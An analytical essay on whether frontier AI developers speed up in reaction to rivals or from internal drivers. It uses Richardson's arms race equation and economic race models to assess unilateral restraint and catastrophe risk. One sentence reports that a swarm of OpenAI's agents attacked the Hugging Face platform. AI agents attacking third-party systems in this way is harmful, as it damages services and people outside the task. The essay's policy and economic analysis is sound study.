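# Do AI developers race because rivals do? Reaction, internal drivers and the prospects of unilateral restraint

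## Two accounts of why AI developers speed up

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current highest level of capability. In late 2026 the leading American ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers trail them by about six or seven months. Commentators usually describe these developers as racing, each hurrying because the others do. But a company can also hurry for its own reasons, and if several did so at once, it would look much the same from outside.

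The difference began to matter in practice in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Whether such a delay slows the whole field or only the company that makes it depends on why the other developers are moving as fast as they are.

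### Three explanations for the same speed

According to the action-reaction account, a developer sets its pace mainly in response to what its rivals do or what it expects them to do. Suppose a company plans to release a coding model in May. It hears that a competitor will release one in March, so it cuts its testing short and releases its own in February. Without that news, it would have kept to its May date.

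The more familiar account in writing about AI risk is that developers speed up because their rivals do. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes corporations that feel they must build and deploy AI quickly to survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds as a reason that whoever reaches a key capability first may capture a disproportionate share of the rewards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the industry's own objection to slowing down, which is that a company that slows may lose commercial leadership to a rival.

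According to the internal-driver account, a developer's pace comes mainly from its own goals, finances, organisation and research opportunities. For example, a company might start a large training run in March because its new data centre opens then, its researchers have a promising method to try and its investors expect growth. It would start the run then even if its closest competitor had shut down the week before.

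A common cause is something that affects all developers at once. Suppose a chipmaker releases a much faster chip, and three companies each train a larger model within the next few months. To an outsider who lines up the announcements by date, the companies would appear to be responding to one another, though none paid any attention to the others. A newly published training method could create the same impression.

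Scholars of military arms races have argued over the same possibilities for decades. The economist Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, cites Dieter Senghaas, who rejected the idea that states escalate in response to one another and thought that national armaments policy followed its own imperatives. Smith also reports a list of explanations by Nils Petter Gleditsch, in which action and reaction is one of many. The list includes domestic interest groups, the character of the state, its relations with other states, and conditions affecting the whole system, such as long economic upswings or technological imperatives.

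The explanations can all be partly true of the same company, and a single episode often fits more than one. During the nine hours in September, for example, the other companies endorsed a slower pace after Amodei published his essay, which looks like reaction. But the events of that summer were also a common cause, since a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and public alarm was rising. On 30 November the leading companies again spoke out within hours of each other, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. That day was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, which could explain some of the timing.

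### What pushes a developer from inside

The internal drivers are a mixed group, and several of them have some rivalry buried in them.

One internal driver is belief in the value of advanced AI. Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who believes this has a reason to move fast even without rivals. Yet Amodei also cites rivals in the same essay, saying that failing to build the technology would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

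Investors and revenue also push developers to speed up. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. Anthropic listed in November and warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", a passage quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post on the company's restraint. Investors want growth whatever rivals do, but they are also paying for a company's position relative to those rivals, so financial pressure is only partly an internal driver.

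Staff ambition is harder to document. People who join a frontier developer to work on the most capable systems will tend to want to work on the next one, and a company that holds them back may lose them. Staff do not always push for speed, though. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their strongest internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

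Compute already bought, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models, also gives a company a reason to speed up. Chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them, so a company that has paid for a large cluster has a strong reason to keep it in use. Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending could account for as much as 2.5 percent of American GDP next year. A company may well have ordered its cluster two years earlier because a rival ordered one, but once the chips arrive, the pressure to use them is an internal driver and will remain even if the rival changes its mind.

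The last driver is AI that speeds up AI research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. In the September essay, he says that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a developer could accelerate without deciding to and without looking at a competitor. He also says that this is starting to happen across the industry, which would make it a common cause of acceleration at several developers as well. In an earlier remark, quoted in Lockwood's notes on the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that behind the public swings of mood there has been a "smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI can do. Steadily improving inputs would be expected to produce smooth growth, but so could companies reacting constantly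 to each other.

### What a developer can adjust

"Pace" covers several separate decisions, and they change at very different speeds.

A company can change the release date of a finished model within days. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, and Amodei later said this probably lost the company a good part of its several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches. Product focus, meaning which customers and uses the company builds for, takes weeks or months to shift because engineers have to finish their current work and move to new projects. Research direction takes even longer, because although a lab can reassign researchers in an afternoon, their new work may not affect a model for many months.

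A developer can quickly change what its existing chips are doing or when a training run starts, but it commits to new data centres a year or more before they operate and cannot easily cancel them. Anthropic's six-week delay was a change of the first kind, moving the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

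Safety rules can be written quickly, but their effects take longer to appear. Anthropic has said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, except for work on safety and security. This rule does not restrict the company until it has trained such a model.

A developer may react to rivals on one of these margins and ignore them on another. It might rush a release to beat a competitor's launch without changing its compute plans, which were fixed long before. Public positions are the easiest to match, as September showed. Products kept coming after the endorsements. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists a cheaper Claude model, a new ChatGPT interface and a Google workplace agent, all in the first eight days of October. Companies had almost certainly done most of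 the work on those products before the essay appeared, so the launches are weak evidence that the endorsements were insincere. A change of pace that began in September would affect training runs first and released products much later.

A developer's example can lead rivals to improve their safety practices and also to speed up. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. That would be a reaction to a rival on safety rules. But he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi goes further, arguing that Anthropic's example induces others to race towards more powerful AI as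 well as better safety, which he considers a bad trade-off if the safety standard is still too low. Neither writer measures the effects he describes.

### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a British physicist and a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. His arms race model has one equation for each side. For one side it is:

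dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Richardson used x and y for the arms of two hostile countries. Here x is one developer's speed, measured as capability gained per month, in any unit, and y is its rival's. The left-hand side, dx/dt, is the rate at which the first developer's speed changes.

The term ky is the developer's reaction to its rival. The larger k is, the more the rival's speed pushes the developer to go faster. The term ax is a drag that grows with the developer's own speed. Richardson thought of it as fatigue and expense, and for a developer it would include the cost of chips, staff and mistakes. Smith points out that one could equally read a as bureaucratic inertia, or as the speed at which a country adjusts towards the level of arms it wants, without changing the form of the equation. The last term, g, is a constant push that does not depend on the rival's speed. Richardson used it to represent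 grievance, but it can also stand for a developer's internal drivers.

The developer's speed stops changing when the three terms cancel out, at x = (ky + g)/a. This formula is the developer's response function, which gives its speed for each speed its rival might choose.

Now take two identical developers and set a = 1. If both follow the rule, they settle at the same speed, and that speed is g/(1 − k). Consider two different worlds:

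- In the reactive world, k = 0.8 and g = 1. Both developers settle at 1/0.2 = 5.
- In the self-driven world, k = 0 and g = 5. Both developers again settle at 5.

An observer who sees two companies each moving at 5 cannot tell whether they are in the reactive world or the self-driven one. Seeing them speed up together does not help either. Suppose better chips raise each company's internal push by a fifth, from 1 to 1.2 in the reactive world and from 5 to 6 in the self-driven one. In both worlds, the two companies speed up from 5 to 6 at the same time.

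If one developer then holds itself to 2, the other slows to 0.8 × 2 + 1 = 2.6 in the reactive world but stays at 5 in the self-driven world. The two accounts make the same predictions until this change, after which they differ by almost half of the rival's original speed. Equal speeds and correlated moves are therefore not evidence for either account, but the rival's response to a change in one developer's pace can be.

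Smith describes the same difficulty in attempts to test the equation on military spending data. Two countries whose arms budgets grow exponentially may be provoking each other. They may also each have a military industry that grows by itself, or both may be responding to a third country.

Two further points follow from the arithmetic. It is tempting to say that in the reactive world four fifths of the speed is "due to" reaction, since ky makes up 4 of the 5. But if g were zero in both companies, both would slow to a standstill, because neither would have anything to react to. Reaction multiplies an internal push and cannot replace it. (If k were larger than a, it would multiply without limit, and the two companies would accelerate for as long as the equation held.)

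The restraint also has to last. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* explain that a country that disarms alone in Richardson's model soon begins to rearm, because its own equation still pushes its arms level up. Similarly, if one developer in the reactive world drops to 2 briefly and then resumes following its rule, the other dips only to about 4 before both return to 5. To bring the rival down to 2.6, the first developer has to keep overriding its own incentives.

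The equation is useful here because it separates two things that people usually conflate when they talk about racing. It still does not describe a company well, and Richardson himself said that it showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### What each account predicts

The two accounts give different predictions whenever something affects only one developer. The numbers below continue the same example, in which both companies start at a speed of 5.

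| What happens | If the developer reacts by matching (k = 0.8, g = 1) | If internal drivers set its pace (k = 0, g = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's breakthrough lifts the rival's speed to 8 | Speeds up to 7.4 | Stays at 5 |
| The only rival collapses | Slows to 1 | Stays at 5 |
| The developer is a lone leader with nobody close behind | Eases off | Keeps going and widens its lead |
| A rival restrains itself unilaterally and holds to 2 | Slows to 2.6 | Stays at 5 |

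The answers in all four rows are the same for a common cause as for internal drivers, but with a common cause, every developer changes pace together when that cause changes.

Real events are harder to interpret than the rows suggest because they can affect other developers in ways unrelated to rivalry. News of a breakthrough tells other researchers that something is possible and perhaps roughly how to do it. They might speed up because the research now looks more promising, which would look the same as reacting to a competitor. When a company collapses, its engineers, customers and chips become available to the survivors, who might then go faster even if rivalry had been driving them. A developer that stops because it has found a danger also warns the others. If they slow down, they may be responding to the danger rather than to the developer's restraint.

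Copying causes a similar confusion. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, buy older training data cheaply and use methods that others have already proven. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another rider's slipstream, and estimates that without it Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too, even if they badly wanted to catch up. This would appear in the equation as a positive k, although nobody in China would have chosen restraint.

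A developer also cannot respond to a change of pace until it notices it, and the time this takes is the detection lag. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of competition between AI firms, assumes that rivals see a company's internal capabilities only after a lag before deployment. On Anthropic's six weeks, Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. So if OpenAI had not slowed by December, we could infer very little about k from that.

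A developer may also react to a rival's slowdown by speeding up, because it sees a chance to pull ahead. Richardson assumed that k was positive, but it can also be negative. With k = −0.4 and g = 7, two identical developers again settle at 5, and when one holds itself to 2 the other speeds up to 6.2. Economists call speeds strategic complements when a rival's slowing makes a developer slow down, and strategic substitutes when it makes the developer speed up. The company that falls to 2.6 and the company that rises to 6.2 are both reacting to a rival, so evidence that developers watch each other closely is not enough to show that restraint would spread. A company could even speed up in both cases, from fear when its rival speeds up and from opportunity when its rival slows down, which a single value of k cannot represent.

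Industry leaders may have another possibility in mind. Martin thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. In the standard version of that game, each player does better by racing whatever the other does. Rivalry would then be the reason for the speed, but neither company's speed would depend on how fast the other was going. In Richardson's terms, the effect of rivalry would be part of g, and k would be zero. Each company could truthfully say that it races because of the other, yet it would continue at full speed if the other slowed down. It might slow down if its rival disappeared or if a common rule limited the pace of every developer.

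## Models of how a rival's speed affects a developer's own

Richardson's equation represents a developer's reaction to its rivals as a number, k, that has to be measured. Economists who model races try to derive the reaction from what each company stands to win, lose and spend. Their models differ on how large the reaction is, and even on whether a developer slows down or speeds up when a rival slows. Most of these differences come from a few assumptions.

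### Patent races

The oldest of these models describe patent races, in which the first firm to make an invention takes the whole reward. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) modelled several identical firms that each pay for a research programme at the start. A larger programme gives a firm a better chance of succeeding in any given month, but the date of success is random.

When a rival enlarges its programme, a firm that was almost sure to win does more research to protect its position, while a firm that was unlikely to win does less because its chances have fallen further. In Loury's model, a firm responds with more research only if its own rate of success is greater than the combined rate of all its rivals plus the rate at which it discounts future income. Equally strong firms cannot meet this condition, so each does less research the more its rivals do. Their speeds are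 strategic substitutes, meaning that if one firm cut back, the others would expand.

Lee and Wilde pointed out a year later, in *Market structure and innovation* (1980), that this result depends on how firms pay for research. In Loury's version, a firm commits its whole budget before the race begins. If it instead pays month by month and stops as soon as anybody wins, a faster rival also shortens the period over which the firm expects to pay. This reverses the result, so each firm works harder when its rivals do. Frontier developers have both kinds of cost, since they commit to data centres well in advance but pay for salaries and electricity as they go.

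In both of these models, no competitor is ahead until one has won. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) let competitors be at different distances from the finish. The leader then makes more effort than the follower, and both make more effort as the gap between them narrows. If the leader paused and the runner-up caught up, both would therefore try harder, whereas a pause by the runner-up would widen the gap and let the leader relax. Anthropic's withholding of Mythos looks more like the leader's pause.

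### Trading safety for speed

A firm that loses a patent race has wasted its research budget, but nobody else is harmed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) added the possibility of disaster. In their model, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

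Teams also dislike losing, to a degree that Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If every team knows how capable the others are, the leading team sets its safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. So at an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.6 accepts a 40 percent chance of disaster, and if the runner-up closes the gap to 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 percent chance. The leader is reacting directly to the rival's capability, and does so even if the rival has done nothing reckless.

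The risk is lower if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1, the risk is 50 percent, compared with 67 percent when every team knows every capability. With five teams, it is 80 percent compared with 83 percent. A developer that cannot tell whether a rival is close behind has to settle on an average amount of corner-cutting, while one that knows it has a close rival cuts almost every corner.

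Every team in that model is trying to win, so the model cannot show what happens if one decides to go slower. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of a rushed system. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

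A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the gain is 12. When c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 15, each country prefers the baseline as long as its rival keeps to it, but accelerates if its rival does, which is a coordination game. So if both countries come to see a rushed system as slightly more dangerous, a rival that would have ignored restraint may match it instead.

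In this model, a country always accelerates if its rival already has, because it bears c either way. This follows from the assumption that two rushed programmes are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if the second programme added to the danger.

### Three developers and one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 working paper by the economist Li Gan, quantifies the same trade-off for companies. It models three equal developers during what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research and keeps that share constant throughout the period. It devotes another 5 percent to safety research and uses the rest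 to serve customers.

If all three developers put 50 percent into research, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan took these figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as a scenario, not an estimate. Halving the research share to 25 percent delays the end of the period by only about four months, because each developer's compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does.

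In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one developer destroys the business of all three. Going slower reduces this danger by giving safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but increases it by keeping dangerous systems in use for more months. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the total hazard over the period. With all three developers at 50 percent, V is 8.3 percent a month.

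Each developer that survives keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π, which is three times B in the baseline. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. A developer that arrives a year ahead of two rivals that arrive together has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive at the same time.

Now suppose one of the three considers taking an extra month. It loses 0.25 percent of its expected value because its income arrives later, and another 2.5 percent because it becomes less likely to win the prize, so the month costs it 2.75 percent. But a delay by one developer out of three removes only a third as much danger as a delay by all of them. The month is worth taking only if V is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Gan's general condition for accepting a month of delay is:

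V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and Gan sets it at 0.075 a month. π, the prize's share of the industry's total value, is one half. With three developers, Nr is 0.75 percent and κ(N − 1)π is 7.5 percent.

When a common rule makes all three developers wait together, nobody's odds of winning change, and the delay reduces the danger at all three. The condition for waiting becomes V ≥ r, a threshold of 0.25 percent a month. Developers would then accept a month of delay for 1/33 of the safety benefit that a racing developer requires.

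Of the 8.25 percent, only the 0.25 percent for discounting is purely internal. Another 0.5 percent arises because the danger is shared, and would remain even if the developers had no interest in beating each other. The remaining 7.5 percent comes from competition for the prize. Gan also considers what would happen if every developer immediately published everything it learned about capabilities. Each developer's research would then move a single shared frontier, so nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule without enforcement. In practice, companies publish late, keep some findings private and have foreign rivals who read what they publish.

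Rivalry accounts for about nine tenths of the hurdle. But the formula includes the number of rivals and the size of the prize, not the rivals' speed, so the contest may belong in Richardson's g rather than in k.

### When one developer slows down alone

The best common rule in Gan's model cuts each developer's research share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 and reduces the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent. The table shows what happens if only one developer makes that cut, or a smaller one, and the other two do what is best for themselves.

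| Research share of the restrained developer | Research share of each rival | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three adopted the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When one developer almost stops, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. Under the model's formula for arrival dates, this delays them by about two months. The rivals cut so little because they still have to beat each other, and the hurdle they face falls only from 8.3 to about 7.5 percent a month.

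Most of the fall in risk from 75 to 57 percent comes from nearly eliminating one of the three sources of danger. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the model's hazard formula would still give a risk of about 61 percent, so their slowing accounts for only about four points of the fall. The larger effect depends on Gan's assumption that each developer is responsible for a third of the danger. If most of the danger came from whichever developer was furthest ahead, removing one of three equal competitors would reduce the risk much less.

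Restraint also makes the developer finish about four years after its rivals and cuts its chance of winning the prize from a third to about 1 percent. With these figures, Gan's payoff formula gives it an expected value about a fifth lower, even though it is more likely to survive. Each rival's expected value roughly doubles, because the world is safer and the rival has one fewer serious competitor. If all three adopted the same restraint, each developer's expected value would be more than three times what it is in the race. On these numbers, a company would have good reason to ask for a common rule but refuse to restrain itself first.

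### Whether rivals slow down or speed up

For small changes of pace, the direction of the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. Gan shows that rivals slow down a little when one developer does so if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller than that.

When one developer falls behind, each of the others becomes more likely to win. Each then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But a head start may also become more useful, which is a reason to speed up. A small lead matters most when a developer's chance of winning is close to even, and a developer with a one in four chance moves closer to that point when a competitor falls behind. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of a developer's value comes from the prize.

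With two developers, N(N − 2) is zero, so any prize makes the rival slow down. The two start with even chances, so when one holds back, the other becomes the favourite and gains less from extra speed. With three developers, the prize must exceed 3B, or half of the industry's total value, for rivals to slow down. With four, it must exceed 8B, or two thirds of the total.

Gan's baseline has three developers and a prize of exactly three times B, so the rivals do not respond at all to a small slowdown. The response to 10 percent restraint in the table, from 50 to 46 percent, appears only because that is a large change. With a fourth developer and the same prize, the incentive would be to speed up. (In Gan's calibration, four developers already race at the maximum possible research share of 95 percent, so they would have no room to do so.)

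The effect of unilateral restraint therefore depends heavily on the number of close competitors. If only two companies were competing at the frontier and one stopped, the other would have nobody close behind, and most of the contest term would vanish. If there were three or more, the rest would keep racing each other. A very large prize makes every developer race harder to begin with, but it also makes them more likely to ease off when a rival drops back.

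Other models are more optimistic. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. According to the University of Chicago's account of the results, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. Speeds are then strategic complements. However, rivals have to believe the commitment, which would be difficult with an unverified delay like Anthropic's.

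A rival's speed may affect release dates differently from research. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but also that a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments, in which case a rival's early release is a reason to wait.

### What the calibration can support

Gan assumed that racing developers spend 50 percent of their compute on research. Gan then calculated that discounting and shared danger could explain 0.75 percent of the 8.3 percent hurdle, and set the strength of the contest to account for the rest. Anything else that makes real developers hurry, such as investors, ambition or a wish to cure diseases sooner, would therefore count in this model as competition for the prize.

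An internal-driver version fits equally well. In this version there is no contest, but developers are very impatient, with a discount rate of 2.75 percent a month, or about 33 percent a year. Nr is then 8.25 percent, and they again choose 50 percent research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. But a developer's best choice no longer depends on its rivals' choices. If one developer almost stopped, the other two would stay at 50 percent, and the risk would fall only to about 61 percent. A common rule would also achieve much less, because developers this impatient would agree on about 3 percent research and a 33 percent risk.

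The results also depend on how dangerous developers believe racing to be. If full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the value of a month at 50 percent research is only 1.7 percent, and the contest has to supply less than 1 percent of that. Below a risk of about 11.8 percent, no contest fits, because discounting and shared danger alone would push developers beyond 50 percent. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a figure of 5 to 10 percent. The survey questions were broader, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, in this model, developers whose leaders privately held such views would race even without a prize to compete for.

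Gan also asks how much of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule is due to the contest, and how much to each developer undercounting the hazard of its own research. The answer depends on which cause is removed first. At the 75 percent level, removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each developer first counts the full hazard of its own research, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the gap.

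| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benefit a racing developer requires for a month of delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Safety benefit required under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
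| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two causes multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the benefit of its delay needs three times as much reason to wait, which triples the effects of both the contest and discounting. So even if every number in the model were correct, it would not follow that competition causes 91 percent of the danger.

The calibration is also sensitive to contest strength and takeoff length. Halving the strength of the contest cuts research from 50 to 8 percent, while doubling it raises research to the 95 percent maximum. If takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months, no contest strength makes 50 percent research a stable choice.

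The fixed research shares may be the most serious limit for the question of restraint. Each developer chooses its share only once, so the fall from 50 to 35 percent compares separate races with and without a restrained competitor. It does not measure how a company would react to seeing a rival slow down. The model therefore leaves out the effect that Harris and Vickers studied, in which a developer's effort changes as the gap opens or closes. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, two firms can change their speed at any moment.

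### More developers

The models are more consistent about the overall effect of adding competitors than about how each competitor reacts. In Loury's patent race, adding firms makes each of them do less research, but the first invention still arrives earlier because more firms are trying. In Gan's baseline, adding developers makes each of them do more research. Two developers put 11 percent of their compute into research and run a 53 percent risk of catastrophe. With three developers, these figures rise to 50 and 75 percent, and with four, to 95 and 81 percent.

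Part of that increase comes from how Gan divides the danger among developers. In the baseline, adding a developer leaves the total danger at a given pace unchanged, so each developer accounts for less of it and has less reason to be careful. In another version, each developer adds the same amount of danger however many there are. Developers then do not necessarily go faster when a competitor enters, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer up to five.

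Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues get a similar result from a different assumption. They hold the industry's total resources fixed, so more firms means smaller firms, whereas in Gan's model each developer keeps its own compute however many developers there are. Dividing the industry among more firms still moves resources from safety to speed, so the finding depends less on the assumption that a new entrant brings additional chips.

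They also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to the University of Chicago account, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but makes AGI safer when the market is below the critical size and more dangerous when it is above. A limit on compute could therefore make a race between a few developers less safe, because they would have fewer resources for safety.

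## Models of whether one developer's stop makes another stop

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals slow down only partly when one developer holds back, but the model doesn't include a developer's choice after seeing another stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study that choice in *Racing to Ruin*. They start with remarks that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic made at Davos in January 2026. Both said they would prefer a slower pace but could not bring it about alone, Transformer reported in *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

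### Why a rival follows a stop at the threshold

In this model, two firms start with equally advanced technology and improve it at the same speed until each decides to stop. Stopping is permanent, but a firm that has stopped keeps selling what it has built. Each firm's profits grow with its own technology and shrink as its rival's improves. While either firm is still advancing, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. It disappears once both have stopped, because the danger comes from developing new technology, not from using it.

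Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped, and the firm is considering one more short step. Its profits are growing at a rate of 0.20 per unit of time and the hazard is 0.15. A step lasting a hundredth of a unit would raise all its future profits by 0.2 percent, with a 0.15 percent chance of destroying them, so the step is worth taking. The firm continues as long as the proportional growth in its profits exceeds the hazard, and then stops. Its discount rate makes no difference, because it affects the gain and the loss equally.

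Because the comparison is proportional, a very profitable firm is not necessarily more eager to continue. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the thresholds for stopping come earlier in a larger market, where firms already earn wide margins and further progress adds proportionally less.

They also assume that a firm gains at least as much from progress when its rival is more advanced. For example, a slightly better model may win many customers for a firm that is level with its rival, whereas a firm far ahead already has most of them. This assumption produces two thresholds. A monopolist, meaning a firm whose rival has made no progress, would stop at the lower one. A firm whose rival is level with it would stop at the upper one.

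The numbers in the following illustration are an invention for the reader and do not come from the paper:

growth rate of profit = 0.30 − 0.06 × own level + 0.02 × rival's level

hazard = 0.06 + 0.04 × own level

For a monopolist, the rival's level is zero. Growth equals the hazard when 0.30 − 0.06x = 0.06 + 0.04x, which gives x = 2.4. For two firms at the same level, the condition is 0.30 − 0.04x = 0.06 + 0.04x, which gives x = 3.0. (The formulas are only reasonable near these values. At a level of 8, they would have both firms' profits falling as their own technology improved, which the model rules out.)

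At a level of 3.0, profit growth and hazard are both 0.18. If one firm stops there and the other sees it immediately, the other has no reason to continue, because from then on its profits would grow at a rate below the hazard. Each firm can work this out in advance and knows that stopping at 3.0 will not leave it behind, so neither goes further.

When one firm stops first, its rival carries on alone until it reaches 2.4 + 0.2 × the level at which the first firm stopped. If the first firm stops at 1, the rival goes on to 2.6, and if it stops at 2, the rival goes on to 2.8. The two stops are weak strategic complements, because stopping one level sooner brings the rival's stop forward by only a fifth of a level.

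However early the first firm stops, the other still advances to at least 2.4, because the technology makes money even without a competitor. In this illustration, internal drivers account for most of the distance, and rivalry adds at most the stretch from 2.4 to 3.0, which carries about a 10 percent chance of disaster. Different numbers would change these proportions. Fudenberg and Koh analyse a contest for market share in which the two thresholds are the same when market share does not depend on who is ahead, and the gap between them widens as market share becomes more sensitive to small differences in capability.

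The firms either stop together at the upper threshold or stop at different levels below it. They wouldn't both stop at 2, for example, because if one expected the other to stop there, it would do better to continue alone to 2.8, and the other would expect this. With the invented numbers, a firm that stops early gives up a lot of its own growth to shorten its rival's advance slightly, so both firms continue to 3.0 unless a rival's progress reduces profits very quickly.

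*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about a winner-take-all race with a large prize. If a catastrophe would harm every player equally, each player faces the same harm whether it moves first or lets a rival do so. The harm therefore doesn't affect its choice, and a larger catastrophe deters nobody. In *Racing to Ruin*, the harm does affect the choice, because a firm that stops at the threshold can expect its rival to stop too, which ends the danger. The papers differ mainly on whether a firm that holds back should expect somebody else to cause the same catastrophe anyway.

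### When news of a stop arrives late

The argument so far requires each firm to see immediately that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the news arrives after a random delay. Until it arrives, the firm that stopped earns less and less as its rival advances, and it still faces the hazard because the rival is still developing. The rival, having heard nothing, can't tell whether the first firm has stopped or is still racing.

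If the average delay is long enough, endless racing can sustain itself. Each firm continues because it expects the other to continue for a long time, even if it stopped today. In a simplified version of the model, this happens when the average detection lag is longer than

(h − a + b) / (r × a)

Here h is the hazard, a is the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, b is the loss from its rival's progress and r is the discount rate. A higher hazard allows a longer lag before news arrives, because racing becomes a worse alternative. The lag must be shorter for firms that are impatient or gain a lot from progress.

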